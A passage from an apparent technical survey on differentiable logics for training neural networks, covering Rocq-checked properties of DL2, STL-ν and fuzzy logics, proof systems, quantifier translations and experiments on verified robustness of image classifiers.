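The types don't check the range of the scores. Every formula becomes an ordinary real number, whether its logic uses the range from 0 to 1 or the whole real line, so the researchers have to prove each range separately. Doing so revealed the scaling errors in the 2023 paper. That paper has a theorem that each expression's value belongs to the set for its type, but the proof omits the Boolean ranges, with the remark that they don't affect it.

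A score based on a relative difference can easily fall outside the fuzzy range [0, 1]. For "5 ≤ −3", the ratio is 8/2 = 4, which gives a score of 1 − 4 = −3. The definitions from 2024 onwards add a cut-off at 0 that prevents this.

The Rocq formalization treats the network as an arbitrary function on vectors, so the theorems hold for every network.

### What Rocq has checked

In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues checked soundness, idempotence, commutativity, associativity and shadow-lifting for six logics, giving a counterexample or an informal argument where a property fails. Two of the proofs were new: the soundness proof for STL-ν without "not", and the missing half of its shadow-lifting proof.

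The 2026 version adds the residuated lattices, the limit of STL-ν at infinite ν, and proof systems. It leaves agreement with Boolean truth to future work, because comparisons between real numbers complicate it. The machine-checked soundness theorems therefore apply only to the 2024 version and its definition of "not".

Proving associativity takes one line for DL2, because addition is associative, but about 100 lines for Yager logic, because the proof has to handle powers and roots. The whole 2026 development has about 9,400 lines, and more than a third of them concern the proof systems.

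The short proof that DL2's implication matches its sum shows what machine-checking contributes. It establishes that, for scores a, b and c, a + b ≤ c exactly when b ≤ −max(a − c, 0). If a > c, the right-hand condition is b ≤ c − a, which rearranges to a + b ≤ c. If a ≤ c, the right-hand condition is b ≤ 0. Both inequalities then hold because DL2 scores are never positive. The proof printed in the paper covers a = c and a > c but skips a < c. A reader fills in that case without noticing, but Rocq doesn't accept the proof without it.

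The researchers refute a law in Rocq by giving one formula that breaks it. Idempotence holds in every fuzzy logic when the score is 0 or 1, so its counterexample needs a score in between. They let p be the atom "1 = 2", which scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 under the relative-difference rule. Idempotence would give "p and p" the same score, but Łukasiewicz logic gives it 1/3 and product logic gives it 4/9.

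The limit at infinite ν is now also a theorem. When the lowest score m is positive, a clause at distance d from it has weight e^(−ν·d). The k clauses that share the lowest score therefore always have weight 1, while every other weight tends to 0 as ν grows. The numerator tends to k·m and the denominator to k, so their ratio tends to m. A second proof covers negative scores.

The proof takes a few lines on paper. It was harder in Rocq because the researchers had to prove that each partial limit exists, and the library had few lemmas about the minimum of a list of arbitrary length. They proved the result for "and" but not for "or", where the limit is the maximum.

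### L'Hôpital's rule and the other half of shadow-lifting

Varnai and Dimarogonas sketched a proof that STL-ν satisfies shadow-lifting, but only for clauses that share a positive score. The sketch does not cover clauses that share a negative score, which is the case that matters when a network violates every clause.

Rocq's analysis library did not define partial derivatives, so Affeldt and colleagues defined them as the limit of (f(a + h·eᵢ) − f(a))/h as h approaches 0, where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. This let them check the slope of 1/M calculated earlier. The hard case is a shared negative score with h < 0.

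In that case, the quotient splits into two parts. One part tends to 1/M. In the other, the numerator and denominator both tend to 0, but the quotient of their derivatives also tends to 0, so by L'Hôpital's rule this part tends to 0. The original quotient therefore tends to 1/M.

The library also lacked L'Hôpital's rule, and formalising Walter Rudin's standard textbook proof exposed a hidden assumption. The rule concerns two functions f and g that tend to 0 as x approaches a from the right. Their values at a itself can be anything, so if a = 0, g could be x for positive x and 5 at 0. The textbook proof applies the mean value theorem on an interval that starts at a, which works only if both functions equal 0 there. The formal proof first replaces f and g with copies that equal 0 at a, then continues as Rudin does. The researchers contributed the rule to the library, without the versions for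 infinite limits, which shadow-lifting doesn't need.

The formal definition of shadow-lifting is narrower than the one in the paper's text. The text requires a positive slope at every shared score except 0, while the printed Rocq definition requires it only at positive scores. DL2 scores are never positive, so the printed theorem for DL2 concerns scores that the logic can't produce. DL2 still meets the text's definition, since a sum has slope 1 everywhere, but a reader can't conclude this from the theorem's name alone. For STL-ν, the researchers prove the negative case separately.

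### Proof systems for scores

A logic usually has rules for deriving one formula from others, as well as a way of scoring formulas. The fuzzy logics have had such rules for decades, but DL2 and the minimum limit of STL-ν had none.

The rules operate on sequents. A sequent "p, q ⊢ r" means that r follows from p and q together. In DL2, a sequent holds if the sum of the scores on the left is at most the sum of the scores on the right. Fuzzy logicians also use hypersequents, lists of sequents separated by vertical bars. A hypersequent holds if at least one of its sequents does. A proof system is sound if every hypersequent it derives holds for all possible scores.

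Hypersequents are needed because scores are numbers, and of any two numbers one is at most the other. In DL2, this fact makes the formula "(if p then q) or (if q then p)" score 0 for every p and q, where "or" is the maximum. The derivation has three steps:

1. Start from "q ⊢ q" and "p ⊢ p", which hold trivially.
2. The communication rule exchanges their left-hand sides and gives "p ⊢ q | q ⊢ p".
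3. The rules for implication and "or" turn this into "⊢ (if p then q) or (if q then p)".

With p = −0.1 and q = −0.4, the sequent "p ⊢ q" fails but "q ⊢ p" holds. The two implications score −0.3 and 0, and their maximum is 0.

Some familiar rules are missing, including contraction, which in classical logic derives "p ⊢ q" from "p, p ⊢ q". Contraction is unsound in DL2 for the same reason that DL2 isn't idempotent. If p scores −0.4 and q scores −0.8, "p, p ⊢ q" holds because the two copies of p sum to −0.8, but "p ⊢ q" fails because −0.4 is greater than −0.8. Adding an unused assumption is sound, because it can't raise the sum on the left.

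The DL2 system covers the same extended version of DL2 as the lattice theorem, so it also leaves out the product "or". It has no rule for "false" or "not". On this fragment, DL2 matches product logic except that it lacks a score for "false". Replacing each score a by e^a turns sums into products and DL2's implication into that of product logic, and it leaves minimum and maximum unchanged. Product logic scores "false" as 0, and e^a is never 0.

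The system for the minimum limit largely copies the one for Gödel logic. It takes the minimum on the left of a sequent and the maximum on the right, so contraction is sound. It also leaves out "not". In classical logic, "p, not p ⊢ q" holds for any q, but with signed scores it can fail: p = 0.2 and q = −0.5 give min(0.2, −0.2) = −0.2 on the left, which is above the −0.5 on the right. One could define "not p" as "p implies false" instead, but then negation would no longer reverse the sign, and the researchers leave the choice open.

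They prove both systems sound in Rocq. Completeness, the claim that the rules derive every hypersequent that holds, remains unproved. As a partial check, they derive the lattice laws inside each system and call this weak completeness. This check could have exposed missing rules, but passing it doesn't show that none are missing.

The researchers propose no proof system for STL-ν at finite ν and doubt that one of the usual kind exists. The commas in "p, q, r ⊢ s" don't record grouping, so the left-hand side has a definite score only if every grouping gives the same score. In STL-ν, different groupings can give different scores, as the pixel example showed. The researchers suggest proof systems for non-associative logics, such as the non-associative Lambek calculus, as a possible starting point.

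### Errors found and gaps filled

| Earlier work | Problem | What the formalisation did |
|---|---|---|
| Ślusarz and colleagues, 2023 | no proof that fuzzy comparisons stay between 0 and 1, and some didn't | corrected the definitions |
| Ślusarz and colleagues, 2023 | no useful soundness theorem for STL-ν | proved one for formulas without "not" |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020 | shadow-lifting only for positive scores, without L'Hôpital's rule | proved both cases |
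| Fischer and colleagues, 2019 | DL2 had no implication that works on scores and no proof system | supplied both |
| Literature on fuzzy proof systems | derivations relied on a variant of the rule for implication without stating it | derived the variant from the standard rules |

The researchers attribute the errors in their 2023 paper to the large number of small cases in the proofs, which is why they turned to a proof assistant.

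The text around a machine-checked proof can still contain errors. Besides the misprinted comparisons described earlier, the 2026 paper interprets Łukasiewicz sequents in a way that would break its own induction. It combines the scores on each side with the Łukasiewicz "and", which cuts off at 0. One rule, called split, turns "p, q ⊢ r, s" into "p ⊢ r | q ⊢ s". If p, q, r and s score 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, both sides of the first sequent score 0, so it holds. But both sequents in the conclusion fail, because 0.6 is above 0.5 and 0.4 is above 0.3. The rule is sound if one adds the shortfalls from 1 without a cut-off, and anything that holds in that stricter sense also holds in the printed one. The theorem is therefore true, but its proof must establish a stronger statement than the one the paper gives.

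### What remains on paper

Affeldt and colleagues proved the positive shadow-lifting results in Rocq but argued the negative ones by hand. They argue that Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic and the minimum limit fail because they use a minimum or maximum and so aren't differentiable everywhere. That argument is too weak, because STL-ν has a kink where all clauses score 0 and still satisfies shadow-lifting. The negative results are still correct, because these conjunctions fail shadow-lifting at ties with a non-zero score.

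There are no formal proofs of scale invariance or weak smoothness for any logic, or of the theorem that idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting cannot all hold together. Ślusarz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the original argument for the theorem fails within LDL, and they left the question open. The 2026 paper doesn't list the theorem among its formalised results. The short proof by the chain rule looks easy to formalise now that the library has partial derivatives.

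QLL isn't part of the development. Affeldt and colleagues regard it as a promising way to combine the algebraic, analytic and proof-theoretic properties, and say they are looking into formalising it in Rocq.

### Verifying the code that computes the gradient

A theorem about a formula doesn't guarantee that the program used in training computes that formula or its gradient. The Rocq development establishes slopes only at ties, and it uses mathematical real numbers, which a computer can't compute with directly.

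*GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for signal temporal logic, including its operators over time. It uses Isabelle, another proof assistant, to define a smooth scoring of formulas over tensors, the arrays that machine-learning software uses, and to prove that the scoring is sound. It also defines a function that computes the derivative and proves that function correct. Isabelle then generates the program from these definitions, so nobody translates the formulas into code by hand.

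This removes a source of error that the Rocq proofs don't rule out, but proofs about real numbers don't cover rounding. In the robustness example, the product of 1,568 violations is positive as a real number but rounds to 0 in double precision, and the gradient computed from a correct derivative formula would also be 0.

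## How are "for all" and "there exists" turned into numbers?

The Rocq proofs described so far don't cover "for all" and "there exists". A property such as robustness needs a "for all" over infinitely many perturbations of an image, so no program can score the formula at each one.

### Finite domains

When a variable has finitely many values, "for all" becomes a conjunction with one clause per value, and "there exists" becomes a disjunction. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen did this for the fuzzy logics, and Ślusarz and colleagues extended it to DL2 and STL-ν. LDL has only two finite types, the Booleans and the indices of a vector, so a finite quantifier usually ranges over pixels or labels.

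The score can depend on the number of values. Suppose every instance of a property is slightly false, with a score of −0.1 in DL2, STL-ν and QLL and 0.9 in the fuzzy logics. Both quantified formulas are then false for any number of instances, but their scores vary:

| Translation | "for all", 10 instances | "for all", 100 instances | "there exists", 10 instances | "there exists", 100 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
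| Gödel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.349 | 0.00003 | 1 − 10^(−10) | 1 − 10^(−100) |
| Yager, r = 2 | 0.684 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DL2 | −1 | −10 | −10^(−10) | −10^(−100) |
| STL-ν | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| QLL, p = 1 | −2.40 | −4.71 | +2.20 | +4.51 |
| QLL, p = 10 | −0.33 | −0.56 | +0.13 | +0.36 |

Gödel logic and STL-ν are idempotent, so combining equal scores gives that same score. In every other row, the score of "for all" falls and the score of "there exists" rises as the domain grows. With only ten instances, QLL counts the false "there exists" as true even at p = 10.

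An engineer can allow for this effect when the domain is a fixed set of ten labels, but a continuous domain would have to be replaced with a grid of n points, where n is arbitrary. In QLL at p = 5, a property that holds everywhere with a margin of 0.5 scores 0.5 − log(n)/5, which is negative for any grid of 13 or more points. As the grid gets finer, DL2's score tends to −∞ for any property that fails on some stretch of the domain, and QLL's score tends to −∞ for every property whose scores at individual points are bounded. STL-ν avoids this because its conjunction is a weighted average.

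### Searching for the worst input

To compare the options for continuous domains, suppose x is distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The correct label's margin over its only rival is 0.5 on 99% of the interval and −0.4 on the remaining strip of width 0.01. The property "for all x, the correct label leads" is false, and the lowest margin is −0.4.

Fischer and colleagues handle "for all" outside the logic. Before each training step, they run projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for the input that violates the rule most. The search starts at a point in the permitted region and follows the gradient with respect to the input, not the weights, towards lower scores. If a step leaves the region, the search moves back to the nearest permitted point. DL2 then scores the formula at the final point, and training adjusts the weights there.

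Ślusarz and colleagues describe this point as the global minimum in the region, but a gradient search can stop at a local minimum or fail to move at all. In the example, a search that starts outside the strip doesn't move, because the margin is flat there. A real network's margin usually slopes. If it sloped down towards the strip from 30% of the interval, one random start would find the failure with probability 0.3, and ten starts would find it with probability 0.97.

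A failed search is therefore evidence for the property but not a proof. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how the network was trained. Flinkow and colleagues report that for networks trained with QLL, performance under such attacks correlates well with what a verifier can prove.

### Averaging over a batch

Logic Tensor Networks, a framework by Badreddine and colleagues, keeps quantifiers inside the logic but gives each variable a finite sequence of values, such as a batch of training inputs. It scores "for all" with a generalised mean of the n fuzzy scores:

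1 − ((1/n)·Σ (1 − aᵢ)^r)^(1/r)

"For all" can be scored as 1 − ((1/n)·Σ(1 − aᵢ)^r)^(1/r), where aᵢ is the truth value, from 0 to 1, of the i-th of n instances. This is Yager's "and" with the sum of shortfalls replaced by an average, so repeating the whole batch doesn't change the score, and no cut-off at 0 is needed. The matching "there exists" is ((1/n)·Σ aᵢ^r)^(1/r). At r = 1, both are the plain average. As r grows, "for all" approaches the minimum and "there exists" approaches the maximum.

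Under the tanh rule, a margin of −0.4 scores 0.620 and a positive margin scores 1. If exactly 1% of the batch lies in the strip, "for all" scores 0.996 at r = 1 and 0.962 at r = 2. But a random batch of 100 points misses the strip with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and then the formula scores 1 at every r.

Ślusarz and colleagues reject this approach because a loss function should approximate the unknown distribution that produced the data, and a finite sequence bypasses that distribution. They object to the definition rather than the implementation, since any program has to work with finitely many inputs. Their own experiments also used random sampling, and they left the search for minima and maxima to future work.

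### LDL's minimised expected value

LDL's definition uses the probability distribution that the quantifier context holds for x. Let g(x) be the score of the formula's body at the input x, let f be the distribution's density, and let B be the ball of radius γ around an input where g is lowest. Ślusarz and colleagues define the score of "for all" as the "minimised expected value":

the limit, as γ → 0, of ∫ over B of f(x)·g(x) dx

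"There exists" uses an input where g is highest instead. The definition applies to every logic and allows quantifiers inside other quantifiers.

As printed, however, the limit is 0 for almost every formula. In the example, a small ball inside the strip has length 2γ. The density is 1 and the lowest margin is −0.4, so the integral is −0.8γ, which goes to 0 as γ does. The same happens whenever the density and the scores are bounded near the lowest point, because the ball's volume shrinks to 0. LDL's background section restricts densities to values between 0 and 1, so they are always bounded.

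If every "for all" and "there exists" over a continuous variable scored 0, they would all be fully true in DL2, where 0 means "true". In the fuzzy logics 0 means "false", so even "for all x, x ≤ x" would be false, and its negation would score 1.

Dividing the integral by the ball's probability repairs the definition. The example then gives −0.8γ/(2γ) = −0.4, the correct worst case. If g is continuous, the repaired limit is the global minimum of g, and the distribution no longer affects the score. Ślusarz and colleagues had considered using the global minimum directly but thought that it wouldn't cover DL2's implementation or other optimisation methods. In DL2's training method, the expectation averages over the training images, while the minimum is taken over the perturbations of each image.

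The definition must also restrict where to look for the minimum. LDL minimizes g over all inputs where it is defined, including those the distribution never produces. If the margin were −3 at x = 2, outside the interval, the ball would have probability 0 and the repaired formula would give 0/0.

In their soundness proofs, Ślusarz and colleagues argue that if a "for all" formula has the top score, its body must have the top score at every input. This is correct for a plain minimum, which isn't the formula they print, so the theorems hold only if "for all" is read as a minimum. A second gap arises because their definition of soundness requires a formula with the top score to be provable in LJ, not just true. A proof of "for all x, 0 ≤ x·x" has to treat x as an arbitrary number, but their arithmetic rule only settles comparisons between two given numbers. The formula has the top score in every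 fuzzy logic, but the rule can't derive it. This gap disappears if soundness is defined by Boolean truth, as in the later Rocq work.

The Rocq framework of Affeldt and colleagues doesn't correct the definition. A separate proposal avoids the problem by using integrals that are averages from the start.

### Means with a tunable exponent

Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, starts from the p-sums that later became QLL's "and" and "or". Capucci notes that their value depends strongly on the size of the domain and that adding up enough false instances can make a "there exists" arbitrarily true. The remedy is to replace sums with means, which are integrals over a probability distribution. On the scale of truth scores, with s(x) for the score at x, the quantifiers are:

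- for all: −(1/p)·log(average of e^(−p·s(x)))
- there exists: (1/p)·log(average of e^(p·s(x)))

These quantifiers are QLL's log-sum-exp connectives with an average in place of the sum. As p tends to 0, both become the plain average of the scores. As p grows, "for all" approaches the lowest score and "there exists" approaches the highest. The next table applies these quantifiers and the generalised mean to the example. The exponent is r for the fuzzy scores and p for the signed ones.

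| Quantifier | Fuzzy scores | Signed scores | Strip's share of the gradient, signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.996 | +0.491 | 1% |
| Exponent 2 | 0.962 | +0.475 | 6% |
| Exponent 10 | 0.760 | +0.059 | 99% |
| Exponent 100 | 0.637 | −0.354 | 100% |
| Worst case | 0.620 | −0.4 | 100% |

The signed score is positive, meaning "true", until p reaches about 11.5. The gradient shifts to the failing strip at much smaller p, so training at p = 10 would concentrate on the right inputs even though the formula counts as true. The integral version of STL-ν gives −0.363 at ν = 3 and always has the correct sign here, but its formula contains the lowest score, so computing it requires searching for the worst input.

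The means make the opposite errors to QLL's log-sum-exp connectives, because a p-mean for "for all" is never below the minimum and one for "there exists" is never above the maximum:

| Quantifier at finite p | A score of at least 0 guarantees truth | Every true formula scores at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "for all" as a mean | no | yes |
| "there exists" as a mean | yes | no |

The distribution also has to match the region the specification describes. Suppose an engineer writes robustness as "for all images x, if x is within 0.1 of the original, then …" and averages over all 784-pixel images with values between 0 and 1. At most a fraction 0.2^784 of them, about 10^(−548), satisfy the premise, so the rule doesn't apply to almost any of the images in the average. Capucci treats the distribution as the bound of the quantifier, like the "in I" of "for all x in I". The engineer should therefore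 choose a distribution on the permitted perturbations.

### Which laws the means keep

According to Capucci, the means keep several laws of ordinary quantifiers. Two "for all" quantifiers can swap places, and raising the score at any input never lowers the result. "For all x, if B(x) then C" also scores the same as "if there exists an x with B(x), then C", as long as C doesn't mention x and the implication subtracts scores as in QLL.

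Capucci also lists monotonicity in the domain. In ordinary logic, a property that holds throughout a region holds in each part of it, so a region should never score higher than one of its parts. The example at p = 5 violates this, since the whole interval scores +0.373 and the strip alone scores −0.4. Monotonicity holds only if the strip keeps its original weight of 0.01, which gives it a score of +0.521, but then the quantifier over the strip is no longer a mean. An engineer who splits a region into parts and averages within each can therefore find failures that do not show up in the average over the whole region.

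No mean at finite p can satisfy the basic rule for "for all". By this rule, a statement c that doesn't mention x entails "for all x, A(x)" exactly when c entails A(x) for every x. If c entails a formula whenever c's score is no higher than the formula's, the score of "for all" has to be the greatest lower bound of the scores of A(x). Capucci tried twice to fit integrals into a category-theoretic form of this rule, but both attempts failed, which Capucci attributes to the idempotence built into the surrounding theory. The proposal also has no proof system yet.

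### What a perfect score guarantees

How the program computes "for all" affects what a perfect score guarantees, even when the formula inside it is sound. For signed scores, any score of 0 or more counts as perfect.

| How the program computes "for all" | Guarantee from a perfect score |
|---|---|
| Minimum, or mean of clipped or fuzzy scores, over a sample | the property holds at every sampled input |
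| Gradient search for the worst input | the property holds at the input that the search returned |
| Exact mean of clipped or fuzzy scores over a region | the property holds almost everywhere in the region |
| Exact mean of signed scores at finite p | large violations are rare |
| Exact minimum over a region | the property holds everywhere in the region |

Testing a property on new random inputs supports a statistical conclusion about the whole region. If the property fails on 1% of the region, the probability that 300 random inputs all miss the failures is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if the property holds on all 300 inputs, we can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. The inputs used in training don't support this conclusion, because training adjusted the network to satisfy the property at those points.

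"Almost everywhere" means that the failures have probability 0. Capucci shows that the means approach an "almost everywhere" quantifier as p grows, because their limit is the essential infimum, the lowest score once inputs of total probability 0 are left out. If the score is continuous and the distribution gives every small part of the region positive probability, the guarantee extends to the whole region. A score below "true" at one input would also be below "true" in a small neighbourhood, which would have positive probability.

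Discontinuous atoms break this argument. DL2 scores "x ≠ 3" as −ξ at x = 3 and 0 everywhere else. Under a uniform distribution from 0 to 10, the average score for "for all x, x ≠ 3" is 0, which means "true", although x = 3 is a counterexample. LDL's repaired definition also gives 0, because the single point contributes nothing to the integral, and only the plain minimum gives −ξ.

For signed scores, if the mean at hardness p is at least 0, the average of e^(−p·s(x)) is at most 1. If a share q of the region has violations of at least v, those inputs alone contribute at least q·e^(p·v) to the average, so q is at most e^(−p·v). At p = 10, at most 1.8% of the region can fail by 0.4 or more. The example, with 1%, is within this limit and gets a positive score. Limiting failures of that size to one in a million requires a p of about 35.

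A "there exists" formula takes less evidence to prove than a "for all" formula, because one sampled input is enough if a sound translation gives the body a perfect score there. A sample without such an input neither proves nor disproves the formula.

Only the last row of the table matches what robustness requires, and training doesn't compute it. A verifier instead proves a lower bound on the minimum over the region.

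### Exchanging "for all" with "and"

In classical logic, "for all x, A(x) and B(x)" is equivalent to "for all x, A(x), and for all x, B(x)". Ślusarz and colleagues call this law quantifier commutativity and find that only Gödel logic satisfies it. The two forms differ in the other logics because A and B can have their worst values at different inputs.

Suppose the permitted region contains only two perturbations. Under the first, "4" beats "7" by 0.5 and trails "9" by 0.4. Under the second, "4" trails "7" by 0.4 and beats "9" by 0.5. In the table, "for all" is the minimum over the two perturbations, and the fuzzy logics use the tanh rule.

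| Translation | One "for all" over the conjunction | Conjunction of two "for all" formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Yager, r = 2 | 0.620 | 0.463 |
| Product | 0.620 | 0.384 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.620 | 0.240 |
| DL2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| STL-ν, ν = 3 | −0.3996 | −0.4 |
| QLL, p = 1 | −0.741 | −1.093 |

If the "and" is monotone, the second form never scores higher than the first, because it combines the two worst cases as if they occurred at the same input. It also needs a separate search for each rival label, while the first form needs one search for the whole conjunction.

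Only Gödel logic passes, as an example with two inputs shows. Suppose A scores a at the first input and "true" at the second, while B scores "true" at the first and b at the second. If joining a clause to "true" with "and" leaves its score unchanged, then "for all x, A(x) and B(x)" scores min(a, b), while "(for all x, A(x)) and (for all x, B(x))" scores "a and b". The law requires these scores to be equal, so "and" must be the minimum. In Ślusarz and colleagues' comparison, this is true only of Gödel logic.

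"For all" can fail to distribute over "and" when "for all" is a minimum and "and" is a different operation. If "for all" instead repeats the logic's own "and" over a finite domain, the distributive law follows from associativity and commutativity, so it holds in DL2, QLL and all four fuzzy logics. It fails in STL-ν, whose "and" isn't associative.

For continuous domains, Capucci's mean restores the law in QLL if both use the same p. The "and" of A and B at x satisfies e^(−p·score) = e^(−p·A(x)) + e^(−p·B(x)), and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Both forms therefore score

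−(1/p)·log(average of e^(−p·A) + average of e^(−p·B)).

In the example with two perturbations, both give −0.741 at p = 1. By the same reasoning, DL2's sum pairs with the average violation, and product logic pairs with the geometric mean. Ślusarz and colleagues had named finding quantifiers that commute with the connectives as a challenge for future work, and the quantifiers in these pairs do.

With QLL's mean, a false "for all" can come out true, whereas an average violation of zero in DL2 still guarantees that the property holds almost everywhere. But a failure on 1% of the region gets only 1% of the weight in DL2's average, and the loss in the example is 0.004.

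Likewise, the corresponding law for "there exists" and "or" holds for Gödel's maximum, and in QLL when "there exists" is the mean with the same p as the "or".

### Quantifiers in Rocq

Marulanda-Giraldo, Capucci and several contributors to the earlier Rocq work have started to formalise quantifiers. In an early project description, *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues say it is uncertain how to give logics with quantifiers a semantics that keeps strong guarantees. The group presented *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq (Extended Abstract)* (2025) at a symposium on AI verification. The proceedings version is *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026).

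Both versions have the same abstract, which lists three goals: a rigorous semantics for quantifiers, proofs of how quantifiers interact with the connectives, and proofs that the resulting logics are sound and complete. The abstract says the researchers "seek" to do these things and states no theorem.

QLL's proof rules also have a machine-checked version, which Capucci and colleagues credit to Janis Bailitis, but the rules contain no quantifiers. Their paper also proves an adequacy theorem, which equates a specification's loss with a numerical degree of satisfaction. They state the theorem only for specifications without quantifiers, so it can cover robustness at one perturbation but not robustness at every perturbation.

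## Do the criteria predict how well training works?

Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced the shadow-lifting criterion because they expected it to speed up learning. So far, experiments haven't shown that logics meeting the criteria produce networks that obey their specifications more often. The clearest large effect comes from how a translation scores a comparison that already holds, which no criterion for conjunctions covers.

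### Two simulated robots

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested their conjunction in 2020 on one task with one simulated robot. The robot starts midway between two circular regions and must visit each at least once in every four-second window. The reinforcement learning algorithm uses only the score of each attempt and never differentiates the formula, so the experiment doesn't test a logic under gradient descent.

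A feedback controller could also steer the robot towards the regions on a schedule. The researchers tried strong, weak and no guidance, and ran the algorithm 25 times for each combination of guidance and conjunction, with ν = 3. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a feasible solution. The other runs settled on a path that would require the robot to move faster than it can.

| Conjunction | Shadow-lifting | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
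|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | no | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| STL-ν | yes | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | 48% | 28% | 92% |

STL-ν satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum, which is the main evidence for shadow-lifting in this experiment. However, the comparison covers only successful runs, and without guidance STL-ν failed in ten runs and the minimum in four. This difference in reliability is also uncertain, because if both conjunctions were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap of six or more failures about one time in nine.

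The arithmetic-geometric mean is also shadow-lifting, but it did worst at every level of guidance. The researchers attribute this to its large rewards for improvement and to jumps in its score, which they think the learning algorithm handles badly.

Dhonthi and colleagues ran a similar test on a simulated seven-joint robot arm. Its hand had to reach three regions, each within its own time window. They tuned nine movement parameters with two optimisers that, again, use only the final score. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far, and CMA-ES samples new parameters around the best earlier ones. The table shows how often the arm met all three constraints during the search.

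| Metric | Shadow-lifting, according to Dhonthi and colleagues | Bayesian optimisation | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space robustness (minimum) | no | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| LSE | no | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Smooth | no | 29.9% | 3.5% |
| Avg | yes | 9.9% | 0% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | 20.0% | 3.7% |
| STL-ν | yes | 27.4% | 6.7% |

The three metrics that the researchers call shadow-lifting average 19.1% with Bayesian optimisation, and the other three average 17.5%. With CMA-ES the averages are 3.5% and 3.4%. LSE is also shadow-lifting, although the researchers label it otherwise, and correcting its label turns the small advantage under Bayesian optimisation into a disadvantage. STL-ν did well with both optimisers, but Avg, which has the same label, came last with both. The researchers give no spread for these figures. Each trial movement took about 25 minutes to simulate, which limited them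 to about 60 trials per search.

### Early tests on image classifiers

Ślusarz and colleagues trained a two-layer network on handwritten digits with each of the logics in LDL. They varied the weights of the cross-entropy and the logical loss, and plotted accuracy against constraint satisfaction. They describe the results as broadly consistent with earlier trends and leave a thorough study to future work.

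Their test can't rank the logics reliably because it looked for violations by random sampling, which rarely finds violations that a targeted search would find. In Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments, networks trained without any logic kept the correct label highest on 94.0% of random perturbations of the digit images, but the verifier could not confirm the property for any image.

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* that the weight of the logical loss is hard to tune and strongly affects how well a logic works. A comparison at a single weight may therefore rank the logics by how well that weight suits them.

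In a later comparison, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained a traffic-sign classifier to give each group of related signs a total probability that was either very high or very low. DL2 and all four fuzzy logics they tried generally improved constraint satisfaction a lot. They also trained networks against perturbations of up to 0.4 per pixel, then ran the verifier on 500 digit images to check whether the logit of the correct label stayed above a threshold. They limited the verifier to 30 seconds per image.

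| Training | Proved at 0.2 | Proved at 0.3 | Proved at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DL2 | 384 | 183 | 73 |
| A fuzzy logic | 368 | 157 | 27 |

The researchers divide these counts by the number of images on which the verifier finished, so 73 proofs become 20.5%. Out of all 500 images, 73 proofs are 14.6%. With either denominator, both logics beat training on data alone by a wide margin, and the gap between the two logics is small at 0.2 and larger at 0.4. This experiment can't test shadow-lifting, associativity or idempotence, because the property is a single comparison with no "and".

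For fuzzy logics, van Krieken found that good training required combining operators from different logics. Such a mixture no longer satisfies some of the logical laws, so this finding is evidence against using those laws to predict how well training works.

### The 2026 comparison

Flinkow and colleagues made the most informative comparison when they introduced QLL. They used MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures, and their own 340 photographs of dice, 68 of which were for testing. For each logic and property, they trained five small networks from different random seeds. They searched for the worst perturbation of each image using the same logic as the training loss. They then ran the Marabou verifier on a random subset of the test images, again with a 30-second limit.

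They tested classification robustness, the exactly-one rule for the dice, and a clothing/footwear rule. The clothing/footwear rule requires a clothing item's correct label to score higher than every footwear label, and a footwear item's correct label to score higher than every clothing label. They also tested not-both, which only forbids predicting two opposite faces of a die at once, and strong robustness, which has no connectives and requires the correct label's logit to stay above a threshold (0.7 for the digits).

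The table gives the average percentage of images for which the verifier proved the property under every permitted perturbation. The parameters are ν = 5, p = 5 and r = 2, and a dash marks a combination that the researchers didn't test. They tested the two robustness properties on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the table gives the MNIST results for those properties.

| Training | Shadow-lifting | Slope once a comparison holds | Strong robustness | Classification robustness | Clothing/ footwear | Not-both | Exactly-one |
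|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | – | – | 2.0 | 0 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| Gödel | no | no | – | 0 | – | 12.4 | 2.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | no | no | – | 0 | – | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| Yager | no | no | – | 0 | – | 11.8 | 3.4 |
| Product | yes | no | – | 0 | – | 12.9 | 3.4 |
| DL2 | yes | no | 24.2 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| STL-ν | yes | yes | 93.4 | 0 | 25.8 | 73.5 | 10.6 |
| QLL | yes | yes | 93.4 | 46.0 | 87.2 | 69.7 | 14.7 |

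On Fashion-MNIST, QLL reached 23.2% on classification robustness, while DL2 and STL-ν stayed at 0%. Compared with training on data alone, training with QLL for classification robustness lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 96.1% on digits and from 87.4% to 85.2% on clothing and footwear.

STL-ν ties with QLL on strong robustness and is slightly ahead on not-both at these parameters, although Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL consistently does better than every other logic. With each logic's best parameter on not-both, QLL reaches 82.9% and STL-ν 82.4%.

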